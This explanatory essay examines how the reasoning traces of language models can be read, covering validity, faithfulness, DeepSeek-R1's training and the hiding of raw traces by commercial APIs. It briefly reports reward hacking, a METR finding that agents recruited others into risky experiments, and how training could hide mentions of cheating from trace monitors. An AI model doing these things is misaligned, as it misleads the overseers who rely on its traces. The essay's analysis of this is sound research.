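# Why the reasoning text of AI models can be read in several ways, and how controlled tasks are used to check it

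## Reasoning traces and three questions one can ask of them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes text, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Asked for 36 + 59, it may first write a few lines about adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, then answer "95". The trace tends to look like a person's scratch work, in ordinary English, and people read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers disagree about whether they should. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would, while Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls the traces "mumblings". The dispute is partly about facts and partly the result of people asking different questions about the same text. Those questions need to be separated before any experiment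 can settle them.

### How a model writes a trace

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. A page of text takes many hundreds of these runs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that each run differs from the previous one only by the single token added to the input.

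The model produces the trace in this way, and then the answer in the same way. Authors have several names for the trace: "chain of thought", "intermediate tokens", or "derivational trace", which Kambhampati and colleagues prefer as a neutral term. Here "reasoning trace", or simply "trace", always means the raw text that a model produces before its final answer. (The companies behind frontier models, the most capable models of their time, mostly show users a summary of it instead.)

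Models tend to give better answers when they write a trace first. The practice began in 2022 as a prompting trick, when people found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to do this unprompted. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in small models trained from scratch on computer-generated school word problems, where difficulty is the number of operations a problem needs. On problems with 15 operations, a model that had learned to write out the steps got 98.8% right. A model that had learned to give only the answer got 24.7%, not far above the 15% or so that always answering "zero" would score. Nearly all of the benefit was on the long problems, so the gap over the whole range up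 to 15 operations was much smaller, at 100.0% against 87.6%.

Why it works is less settled. The usual explanation is that one pass through the model can do only a limited amount of calculation, and a long problem needs more. Once the model has written "18 + 3 = 21", the 21 is part of the input, and later passes can use it without working it out again. Kambhampati and colleagues think the reasons are less clear and offer a different explanation, which they label speculative. For a given problem, there may be some string of tokens that raises the probability of a correct answer when added to the prompt, and training may teach the model to generate such strings. The strings need not make sense to a person. Both explanations predict that accuracy goes up, so we can't tell which is right from the increase alone.

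### How developers train such models

Developers start from a base model that has learned to predict the next token on a very large body of text. In outline, they then train it in two further stages. In one, they train the model to imitate worked examples, each consisting of a problem, a trace and an answer. The traces may come from people, from a search program that records its own steps, or from another language model. In the other stage, outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and a program checks each final answer but does not grade the trace. Training then makes outputs that ended in a correct answer more probable.

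The best-documented historical case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Many stronger models have followed since it appeared in January 2025, but few large models have a training recipe this open. DeepSeek first trained a version named R1-Zero without the worked examples. For each question, the procedure sampled 16 outputs and rewarded each one for a correct answer and separately for putting the trace between the prescribed tags. For mathematics, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the reward for a correct answer is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.

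The procedure then turns each reward r into an "advantage", which measures how an output did relative to the other 15:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, ignoring the tags. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of the whole output, both trace and answer, according to its advantage. An output with an error in its third line that still reaches the right number therefore gets the same +1.73 as a flawless one, while a derivation that is sound until a slip in the last line makes its answer wrong gets −0.58.

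This made R1-Zero's answers much more accurate. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its traces grew much longer. DeepSeek left the reasoning ungraded because using a neural network as the grader makes reward hacking more likely, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good.

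"Ungraded" is strictly true only of R1-Zero. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a stage of worked examples for the released model, R1. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more of them the same way. Later training added a reward for the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language, which lowered accuracy a little. It also added a safety model that read the trace along with the answer. These additions reward readable and harmless text, but none of the rewards depends on whether each step follows from the one before. According to the same supplement, the rewriting was done mainly for product reasons, since users find a first-person trace more engaging. DeepSeek concedes there that the style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users".

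Training a model of this kind therefore puts strong pressure on its answers, some pressure on the style of its reasoning traces, and very little on anything else about the traces.

### Validity, faithfulness and what the reader understands

A trace is *valid* if its steps correctly derive the answer under stated rules. Checking this requires ground truth, an independent standard for marking claims right or wrong. Here, that standard is a set of rules and a way to apply them. Anyone can check column addition with a pencil. In a controlled synthetic task, researchers use a family of generated problems for which they know the training data, the correct steps and the correct answers. They can then write a validator, a program that replays a trace step by step and reports the first rule it breaks. No such program exists for ten pages of free English about a medical case. Checking validity does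 not require looking inside the model.

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Checking this directly would require a record of that computation that could be compared with the text, and no complete record of this kind exists for large models. Researchers come closest by identifying patterns of activity inside a model, altering them, and observing how the output changes. Anthropic used this approach in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) and says that it captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. Checking that a trace is valid does not establish that it is faithful, and Puduppully and colleagues, who check every step of their traces with a program, state that they do not measure faithfulness.

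Another question is whether the *end-user reading*, the meaning a person takes from a trace by reading it as ordinary language, matches how the model uses the text. Researchers can easily find out what people took a passage to mean by asking them, but determining what part the passage played in the computation requires the same record that is missing for faithfulness. Experiments with human readers therefore usually measure something easier, such as whether the trace helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

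The sum from the beginning shows that these questions can have different answers. Anthropic's researchers looked inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one computing the rough size of the sum and the other its exact last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1, and so on. This explanation is a valid derivation, since every step is correct and the steps lead to 95, but it is an unfaithful description of how the model computed the sum.

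The model gave this explanation afterwards, on request, so it is not a trace in the sense used here. If the model had written the carrying steps first, the 5 and the carried 1 would have been part of its input when it produced "95", and it might well have computed the answer from them. One has to test whether a model does this in a given case.

Small changes to the text give other combinations. If the trace reads "6 + 9 = 14, write 5, carry 1" and still ends in 95, it is invalid but the answer is right, and the error alone does not show what computation produced the answer. If the trace instead reads "6 + 9 = 15, so 5 r 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; 95", and the model really uses these steps with the 1 as the carried digit, the derivation is correct and the trace is faithful. However, a person who learned at school that "r" stands for "remainder" will misunderstand it.

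The answer is 95 in all of these cases, so they all score the same on answer accuracy, which is the share of final answers that are correct, regardless of what is in the trace. It is called "plan accuracy" in studies where the answer is a route through a maze. Most evaluations of reasoning models report answer accuracy and nothing about the trace.

The choice of problems also matters. Problems are *in distribution* if they resemble the training problems in kind and difficulty, and *out of distribution* if they do not. Puduppully and colleagues generated their own training set, with problems of up to 15 operations, so they know that anything longer is out of distribution. The model that writes out its steps scored 98.8% at 15 operations, 83.3% at 20 and 58.0% at 23. Since accuracy can fall that fast just outside the training distribution, there is no reason to assume that validity or faithfulness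 will hold there, and a claim about either should specify the kind of problem used to check it.

### Who relies on traces

The largest group of readers is people who cannot verify the answer they have been given, such as a student with a chemistry problem beyond their level. They need the trace to be valid and need to be able to notice when it isn't. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people in this position on a set of answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw a trace judged 64.5% of the answers correct, against 57.3% for those who saw the answer alone. This is modest evidence, with 25 people in each group, and it is mixed. Of the answers that people accepted, 41.9% were wrong with a trace and 47.3% without. Someone who concluded that the trace was no guide would have to check the answer itself, by calculation,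 with a program made for that class of problem, or by asking an expert, which Kambhampati and colleagues recommend in any case.

Developers read traces to find bugs, so faithfulness matters most to them. Suppose a booking assistant gets a date wrong, and its trace contains the line "the user writes the month first". The obvious repair is to add an instruction about date formats. If that line had no influence on the answer, the repair will either do nothing or seem to work for an unrelated reason until the fault returns. To check the line's influence, a developer can change it, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

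Safety staff read traces for signs that a model is cheating on a test or going beyond what it is allowed to do. Much of this work now concerns agents, which are models that use tools and take actions with little supervision. Puduppully and colleagues cite an investigation of August 2026 in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents. METR reported that agents coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments, and that one agent's trace included text about giving up its own success for the good of the group. If such text does not reflect what drove the agents' actions, a harmless-looking trace gives no assurance, and an alarming sentence is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems. Staff who distrusted the traces would rely more on the commands the agents ran, the files they changed and the messages they sent. Similarly,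 Kambhampati and colleagues treat tool calls separately from the trace because a command has a meaning outside the model, whatever purpose the text before it served.

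## Why the same trace can be read in several ways

Someone who reads a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer assumes that the written steps are the ones the model went through and that the model uses the words in their ordinary sense. Both assumptions may be true of a given trace, but neither follows from the fact that writing a trace improves the answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) shows why by examining what the text does for the model, apart from what it means in English.

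### The trace as the model's only memory

Levy and colleagues put the token-by-token procedure into one line:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(0) is the user's question, and S(k) is the question followed by the first k tokens of output. M is a single run of the model, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end. The formula has no term for memory because no information beyond the tokens carries over from one run to the next. Models do store some intermediate results in a key-value cache to save time, but they would compute the same results again from the same tokens, so the cache adds no information.

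Levy and colleagues compare a model writing its reasoning text to a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. To solve anything long, they would have to leave themselves notes. They might do several sums in their head and write down only the result. They might also use abbreviations, or a private code that looks like gibberish to anyone else.

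Levy and colleagues take the trace to be the model's *state*, which in computing means the information a process needs in order to continue. A state only has to contain what the next step needs, unlike a log, which records what happened so that somebody can read it later. They also object to the usual comparison with a scratchpad, because a person with a scratchpad also has a memory, while the model has only the text. On this account, changing the trace can change everything that comes after it, so the trace matters a great deal to the answer whether or not it also describes how the model got there.

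### What a list of Catalan numbers leaves out

To make the point concrete, Levy and colleagues replace the language model with a function simple enough to understand completely. It computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems. The first number is C(0) = 1, and the rule for the rest is

C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0)

The rule for the next number is to write the list so far, write it backwards underneath, multiply each pair and add the products. For example, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. The function runs six times to produce the sixth number. Each time, it reads the question and the list so far and adds one number, ending with 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42.

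The function used the first five numbers to get 42, but few people would accept "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" as an explanation of how it got there. Levy and colleagues ask why a language model's intermediate steps should be any different, and they use the example to identify two misconceptions.

One is the misconception of *completeness*. The list contains the results but none of the multiplications that produced them, and it doesn't determine what the calculations were. The Catalan numbers also obey a shorter rule, in which each number is the previous one times a fraction that depends only on its position. The step from 14 to 42, for example, is 14 × 18/6. A function that used the shorter rule would write the same six numbers, so reading the list can't tell the two functions apart, but editing it can. If the 2 is changed to a 3 before the last run, the function that adds up products writes 47, and the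 one with the shorter rule still writes 42.

The list can also have gaps. Suppose the function works out two numbers in each run but writes down only the second. It then needs three runs instead of six, and it writes 1, 5, 42. (Levy and colleagues give 1, 2, 5, which seems to be a mistake, since their own rule gives 1, 5, 42.) The function has to work out the missing numbers again in each run. A reader who took the list for the whole derivation would not find a way to get from 5 to 42 in one step.

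The other misconception, *shared meaning*, is that the entries in a trace mean what a human reader would take them to mean. A function could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. Its trace would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would subtract 10 from the last entry to report 42. The trace would be as useful for the computation as before. But a person who read "24" as 24 would misunderstand it, and a validator that compared the list with the rule for Catalan numbers would reject every entry, although the function had made no mistake.

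These examples prove that a useful trace *can* be incomplete or coded, but they don't show how often real traces are. Levy and colleagues list it as established that the trace "is not a faithful explanation", but the studies they cite support only the weaker claim that one can't rely on it to be faithful. They also concede that training may favour traces that work roughly the way they read, because "21" nearly always means 21 in the text a base model learns from, and a private code would take extra work in every run. They cite research by Constantin Venhoff and others for this hypothesis.

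That concession seems right for numbers. If a later step depends on the 21, the trace has to contain it in some form, and the ordinary form is the easiest. The concession is less reassuring for a phrase like "hmm, wait". No later step depends on a value in that phrase, so its use can drift from the ordinary one without causing an error.

### Three explanations of "Wait, let me check that"

Suppose a trace contains "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, let me check that. 17 × 6 = 102." The sentence "Wait, let me check that" has at least three explanations.

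A phrase that announces a check may introduce a real one, in which the model repeats the calculation and the result determines what comes next. The phrase may also be a habit of style. People write such things in worked solutions and forum posts, so a model that has learned to predict their writing will write them too, and it might have made the same correction without the announcement. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that human-sounding passages may imitate "cultural routines" in the training data. The phrase may also have a function unrelated to checking. Levy and colleagues suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something else entirely. For instance, it could mark the point after which the model tends to switch methods, whether or not the current method is working.

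An experimenter could separate these explanations because they predict different outcomes. The experimenter would cut off many traces just after a calculation and prepare two versions of each, one with the right result and one with a wrong one. The model would continue each version twice, once with the phrase added and once with something neutral such as "Next", and the experimenter would compare the final answers. If the phrase introduces real checks, adding it should improve the answers when the calculation is wrong and have little effect when it is right. If it is a habit of style, adding it should make no difference in either case. If it has some other function, adding it should change the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The outcomes would probably fall somewhere in between, since the phrase may introduce a check in some traces and be only a habit in others.

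Reading a sentence in the trace more carefully does not show which interpretation is right. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) compares how users interpret phrases such as "aha" and "let me think" to a Rorschach test, in which what people see in an inkblot comes mostly from themselves.

There is at least some evidence that the reflective sentences in the traces of DeepSeek's R1 are a matter of style. In the worked examples that gave R1 its conversational tone, the company also preferred traces that begin with understanding the problem and go on to detailed reasoning with "reflection and verification". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the vivid patterns in the model's traces "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The mere presence of reflective sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model came to need them. The checks may still be real, since a model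 can learn a habit from examples and also benefit from it.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known reading of a reflective phrase concerns R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without such examples. The company prints part of a trace in which an intermediate version of the model tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again, and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek's caption describes this as the model learning to rethink in an anthropomorphic tone, and says it was also an aha moment for the researchers.

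The lines that follow contain no obvious discovery. The model writes that it will go through the problem again step by step. It squares both sides, isolates the root and is about to square again, as it did the first time, when the printed passage ends. A person might have realised at this point that the fourth-degree expression factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a), which leaves two quadratic equations to solve. The model may have found this later, but in the printed lines it starts over, and the word "aha" is the only sign of a realisation.

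DeepSeek also uses "aha moment" for a stage of training in which the word "wait" suddenly becomes more common, and it supports this with word counts. Three experts each listed words that suggest reflection, then merged their lists into a single list of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "verify" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly occurred early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

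Counting words needs no human rater, so the experts' judgement affects only the choice of words, and merging their lists hid any disagreement about that choice. The timing is a bigger problem, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and reports that outputs became much longer at that point. Longer outputs contain more of most words, and "but" and "however" are common in any prose. The reading would be weaker if the rate per thousand words had stayed flat, or if "wait" were as common after correct steps as after mistakes. DeepSeek's account of the counts doesn't show whether either is true.

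### Sorting sentences into behaviours

Units larger than single words might be more informative. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to four "cognitive behaviours" that were more common in Qwen's outputs from the start: verification, backtracking (giving up an approach that fails), subgoal setting, and backward chaining (working from the target back to the given numbers).

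A language model, GPT-4o-mini, applied the labels. For each trace, it answered one question per behaviour, with examples provided, and reported how many times each of the four behaviours occurred. Gandhi and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. The four categories are nevertheless now in common use. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), a study of how traces differ between models, uses them as its human-defined baseline and names other studies that do the same.

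How much of a behaviour one finds depends on the rules for labelling and counting it. The classifier instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) allow exactly one label per step. Finding a failure counts as verification, and changing course after it counts as backtracking, so the labelling of "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high, so try 7 × 35 instead" depends on where one divides the line into steps. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has six behaviours instead of four, including summarising, and counts each at most once per response. A response with nine checks would score one under that rule and nine under Gandhi and colleagues' rule. None of these rules is wrong, but whether a claim such as "this model verifies more" holds depends partly on which rule is used.

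A model can also stop describing its checks while still doing something like checking. Early in training, Qwen wrote sentences such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it hit the target, without commenting on the failures. Gandhi and colleagues call this implicit checking. A classifier that looks for explicit statements would presumably count less verification, even though the model had become better at the task.

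Besides labelling traces, the researchers trained the models on about a thousand Countdown examples before the reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the examples to display particular behaviours. After priming, Llama caught up with Qwen. When the examples instead contained only placeholder tokens, as many as in the real traces, Llama stayed at roughly 30 to 35%, so extra length alone did not help. When the examples displayed the behaviours but all their solutions were wrong, Llama did as well as with correct ones.

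Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correct solutions and are a cause of the improvement. The experiment supports a causal role for something in those texts beyond their length, but it is less clear what. A solution that ends in the wrong number can still contain sound arithmetic and correct comparisons with the target, so wrong answers do not make the checks meaningless. The experiment lacks a control with the same phrases but broken checks, such as comparing every result to the wrong target. If Llama had improved just as much after training on such examples, it would be hard to maintain that verification caused the improvement, and the format would be enough to explain it. Even then, one could object that the examples may only have given the model a way of writing, which it learned to use for real checks during the later reinforcement learning because those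 checks led to correct answers.

### Phases and voices

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) find that R1's traces follow a consistent overall structure. The model defines the problem, breaks it down and reaches an interim solution, then goes through repeated cycles of "reconstruction" before the final answer. It often tries a new way of setting up the problem in early cycles, but later tends to go back over set-ups it has already considered, which the researchers call rumination. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where the model reconsiders.

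The researchers identified these phases by reading traces, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, another language model then extracted the passages. The scheme would fail as a description of the text if independent readers could not find the same phases. Deleting some of the cycles and finding accuracy unchanged would refute the further claim that they contribute to the answer. Marjanović and colleagues call the traces "thoughts" but say in a footnote that they do not assume any likeness to human thoughts.

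Training is a simpler explanation for at least part of the structure. The order Marjanović and colleagues found, with the problem first and then reasoning with repeated re-examination, is close to the one DeepSeek says it preferred in its worked examples. When they later looked at two other models on mathematics problems, Qwen3 resembled R1, but OpenAI's gpt-oss had a very different pattern. Solving mathematics problems therefore doesn't require this structure, and differences in training are a likely reason some models have it.

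Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, read the same kind of text as a conversation. They argue that reasoning models do better because they simulate an exchange between perspectives with different personalities and expertise. They collected traces on 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark four conversational behaviours, such as asking and answering a question or setting two viewpoints against each other, and twelve social roles from a scheme for studying human groups. They compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base but lacks the reasoning training. After adjusting for length, the share of traces with question-and-answer sequences was about 35 percentage points higher for R1, and the share with shifts of perspective was about 21 points higher.

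The labelling by Kim and colleagues is the best documented of those discussed here. Gemini's labels agreed with those of a human rater at an intraclass correlation of 0.756, where 1 is perfect agreement, and with those of GPT-5.2 at 0.875. These figures show that different raters find conversation in the same places. They measure how the text reads to an end user, and would be just as high if the model had only picked up a conversational style. It may also matter that Gemini agreed more closely with another language model than with the human rater. In one example, from a chemistry problem, R1 writes, "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." Kim and colleagues cite this as disagreement, but it could equally be read as a single speaker correcting a slip.

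Their training experiments give more direct evidence on whether the conversation helps. Kim and colleagues rewarded base models only for accuracy and correct formatting, yet conversational behaviours became more common. Models that had first learned from dialogue-like traces also improved faster than models that had learned from monologues, particularly early in training. If the monologues had worked just as well, the reading would have lost its main support. However, the comparison depends on how well the two sets of texts are matched. If the dialogues also contain more checking, that could explain the advantage, and the conversational form might contribute nothing.

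Kambhampati and colleagues object that analyses of this kind are often qualitative and fail to connect the story in the trace to the final result. This objection fits the analysis of phases in R1's traces, but it applies less to the work of Gandhi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, who changed the texts a model learned from and measured the effect.

A line such as "But wait, 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" could count as two reflective words for DeepSeek, a verification for Gandhi and colleagues, part of a reconstruction cycle for Marjanović and colleagues, and a disagreement for Kim and colleagues. These labels can all describe the text correctly. They conflict when each is offered as the reason the model gets the answer right, and agreement among raters cannot show which explanation is correct.

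### Does "aha" mark an internal change?

Kambhampati and colleagues make a more general argument against reading the aha moment as a sudden insight. A person says "aha" because something has suddenly changed in their mind. They argue that the model has no internal state in which this could happen, only an input that has grown by one token.

Levy and colleagues start from the same premise, and it is correct about memory between runs, but the conclusion is too strong. Within each run, the model computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, that depend on the input. A single extra token, such as "not" in a request, can change them considerably. On Levy and colleagues' account, the text is the model's only state, so adding a token changes that state.

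A better argument against taking "aha" as a report comes from the way the software picks tokens. Suppose that after some line the model gives "wait" a probability of 30% and "so" a probability of 60%, and the random draw produces "wait" in one run and "so" in another. The activations were identical up to the draw, so the "wait" in the first run can't report an event inside the model that was absent from the second. The 30% could still carry information. If the probability of "wait" is regularly higher after mistakes than after correct steps, then something in the model responds to the mistakes.

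Experiments on activations give the other side its strongest evidence. Researchers look for a *feature*, a pattern of activation that appears with a certain kind of text. They can then steer the model by adding the pattern while it is writing:

new activation = old activation + strength × feature

Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies that link such features to frequent use of "wait", "but" and "however", and to behaviours such as checking and backtracking. In their own experiment, they took a small model trained on R1's outputs and steered a feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation. The model's answers became more accurate, which they attribute partly to an increase in strategies such as verification and backtracking. Steering also activated a wider range of features that they associate with different personalities and kinds of expertise.

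At least one pattern inside the model accompanies expressions of surprise, and changing it changes how well the model solves problems. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such expressions correspond to nothing inside the model. But the result is far from showing that an "aha" produced without steering reflects a realisation. Researchers name a feature after the text in which it tends to appear, so the label "surprise" is already an interpretation. The experimenter also chooses how strongly to steer the feature, and may push it beyond any level it reaches naturally. And since the small model learned from R1's traces, it may have learned that expressions of surprise come before a second attempt. Steering would then raise accuracy by producing more second attempts, without any insight.

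A useful comparison would be to write the surprised words into the trace by hand, without changing the activations, and check whether accuracy rises as much as it does with steering. If it does, the words help because they are part of the input to later runs, and we need not assume that they report anything. If steering helps and the words alone do not, the phrase is at most a visible sign of a process hidden from the reader of the trace.

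## What is missing when the trace comes from a frontier model

Several of the experiments that could settle how to read a sentence in a trace require the model's training data or activations, and for most frontier models nobody outside the company has either. Valmeekam and colleagues give this as their reason for studying small models. They call the meaning of a trace from R1 or a similar model "nearly impossible to check" for three reasons. The trace can meander for dozens of pages. It consists of "multiply-interpretable natural language without a concrete ground truth", so two readers can disagree about a sentence with no way to settle who is right. And the model that produced it went through long training on data that outsiders can't inspect.

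Ambiguity is harder to overcome than length or secrecy. A long trace only takes more work to check, and a company could end the secrecy by publishing its files. The trace would still be ambiguous, because no file records which derivation a page of English represents.

### What the training records would show

Suppose a model writes a flawless derivation for a competition problem. A researcher with access to the training data could search it for the problem. If it contains nearly the same solution, with the same variable names and the same remark at the key step, the model may have recalled the text and might fail on the same problem with different numbers. If nothing similar turns up, recall is much less likely, though a search can miss a paraphrase. Valmeekam and colleagues raise this possibility of recall when they write that any meaning a person finds in a trace "might be a fortuitous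 coincidence", due to similar explanations in the training data.

The full training procedure would show whether the developer ever rewarded the trace itself. R1's traces mostly keep to one language, and readers know that a reward contributed to this because DeepSeek disclosed it. Without such a disclosure, outsiders can't tell which features of a trace the developer trained for. If a company had penalised traces that mention cheating, for example, the absence of such mentions would be weak evidence that the model doesn't cheat. Valmeekam and colleagues note that training usually leaves the trace ungraded, but any particular model may be an exception. Someone who knew the full procedure could train two copies of a model, one with the reward on the trace and one without, and compare how they write and behave.

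### The raw trace, or a summary of it

Users of the leading commercial models in late 2026 don't have access to the text whose meaning is in dispute. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its current documentation for developers, explains that no setting returns the raw trace, though developers can get a summary written by a different model. On recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default, and its field comes back empty. The response still includes the full trace in encrypted form so that the model can use it later in the conversation, and developers pay for all of its tokens. On several of these models, developers who ask for the reasoning as part of the answer may get a refusal.

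Anthropic's earlier model Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, according to *Extended thinking*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude 4 models return summaries instead, and AWS told customers who wanted the full trace to contact their account team. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason for the summaries in an older version of its own documentation, *extended thinking*.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its guide to reasoning models, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, says that customers pay for the reasoning tokens but cannot see them, and that the interface passes them from one call to the next as opaque items. Developers can request a summary using the settings "auto", "concise" or "detailed", according to a reply to JD42's complaint on the company's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. A request doesn't guarantee a summary. In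 another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply giving the company's internal position calls missing summaries from the older o3 model "known and expected" under some conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. Google also switched its Gemini models to summaries during 2025.

Some downloadable models provide their full traces, including DeepSeek's R1, as Kambhampati and colleagues note. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss, its downloadable model, to return the raw trace by default, but says that its own hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

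An example in Anthropic's documentation shows what a summary hides. The question is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary reads, in essence:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, and anyone can check by hand that the derivation is valid. But the summarising model wrote these lines, so their validity doesn't show that the raw trace was valid. If the raw trace contained a slip and a correction, or several false starts, a summary that keeps only the key ideas could look exactly the same.

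The raw traces do exist, and companies can share them when they choose, as METR's analysis of raw agent traces shows.

### People and models as judges of single steps

Even with the raw trace and complete training records, a researcher would still have no reference derivation, a known correct sequence of steps to compare with the text. Research on latent reasoning models, which carry out their intermediate steps in lists of numbers instead of words, suggests how much a reference helps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes two methods of finding out what these numbers encode. If the correct trace is known, the researchers test whether the model encodes its steps. If not, they first have to guess which step a given position might encode, then test the guess with three altered versions of the problem, each changing one of the numbers that the step relies on. The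 second method works only if the model solves the altered problem in the same way and without miscalculating, so the researchers have to assume more when they have no reference.

For traces in English, the oldest substitute for a reference is a person's judgement of each step. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI released about 800,000 such judgements of steps in maths solutions. Kambhampati and colleagues recount that developers have used labels like these to select traces in which every step is correct, and to train *process reward models*. A process reward model reads a problem and the steps so far, and predicts how a person would label the latest step. Developers can then label traces without people, but the model can be no better a reference than the labels it learned from.

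In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), participants reviewed French traces that the researchers had already divided into steps. Each step had a tag for its type and a list of the earlier steps it depended on. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the tag was the most appropriate one and whether the list was complete, with no unnecessary steps. Judging the list is harder, because a line such as "so x must be even" may depend on the line before it, on a remark two pages earlier or on both, and two careful readers can choose differently without either making a mistake. As with Kim and colleagues' labels, agreement between participants would only show how people read the text.

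Valmeekam and colleagues object that manual evaluations usually require the researcher to read some intent into the text, and that automated ones rely on other language models, which are themselves unverified and pick out errors unreliably. The objection applies to the sentences between the calculations, which give the reason one line follows from another, fill in an unstated assumption, or show whether the model has dropped an earlier approach. It goes too far for the calculations themselves, because a reader can mark "17 × 6 = 112" as wrong without guessing what the model intended.

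### Translating the trace into a formal language

If the difficulty is the English, one could translate the trace into a language in which every statement has a fixed meaning and have a program check it. In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this as far as possible and passes the rest to a language model. In a made-up example, a shop has 20 apples, sells 4 in the morning and half in the afternoon, and a model is asked how many remain. Its trace says, "Take away the 4 and then half, so 8 are left."

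A language model first reads the problem without the trace. It lists the initial facts (20 apples), lasting assumptions (apples stay whole), the starting values of any variables, the goal, and the constraints that have to hold at every step or at the end (the number of apples can't fall below zero). A second call to a language model then receives the problem, this list and the trace, and translates the trace into typed steps. An "assume" step takes over something from the list, a "compute" step contains a formula, a "deduce" step names a rule of inference and its premises, and a "conclude" step states the result. The apple trace might become two compute steps:

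apples = apples − 4, new value 16
apples = apples / 2, new value 8

A program then checks that every step has the required parts and refers only to earlier steps. It evaluates each formula with the current values and compares the result with the value stated in the step. After each step, it also evaluates any constraint written as an expression, such as "apples ≥ 0". These checks are deterministic, so the same translation always gets the same verdict. A language model checks the constraints that exist only in English, all assumptions and deductions, and whether the conclusion follows. If any check fails, the original model receives a description of the error and writes a new trace, up to five times.

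The apple trace passes, but the translator could also have taken "half" to mean half of the original 20. The second step would then be "apples = apples − 10, new value 8", and the program would reject it because 16 − 10 is 6. The program works correctly in both cases, but its verdict depends on how the translator interpreted "half" before the program ran. The translator also had access to the claimed result, so it could have chosen the interpretation that fits.

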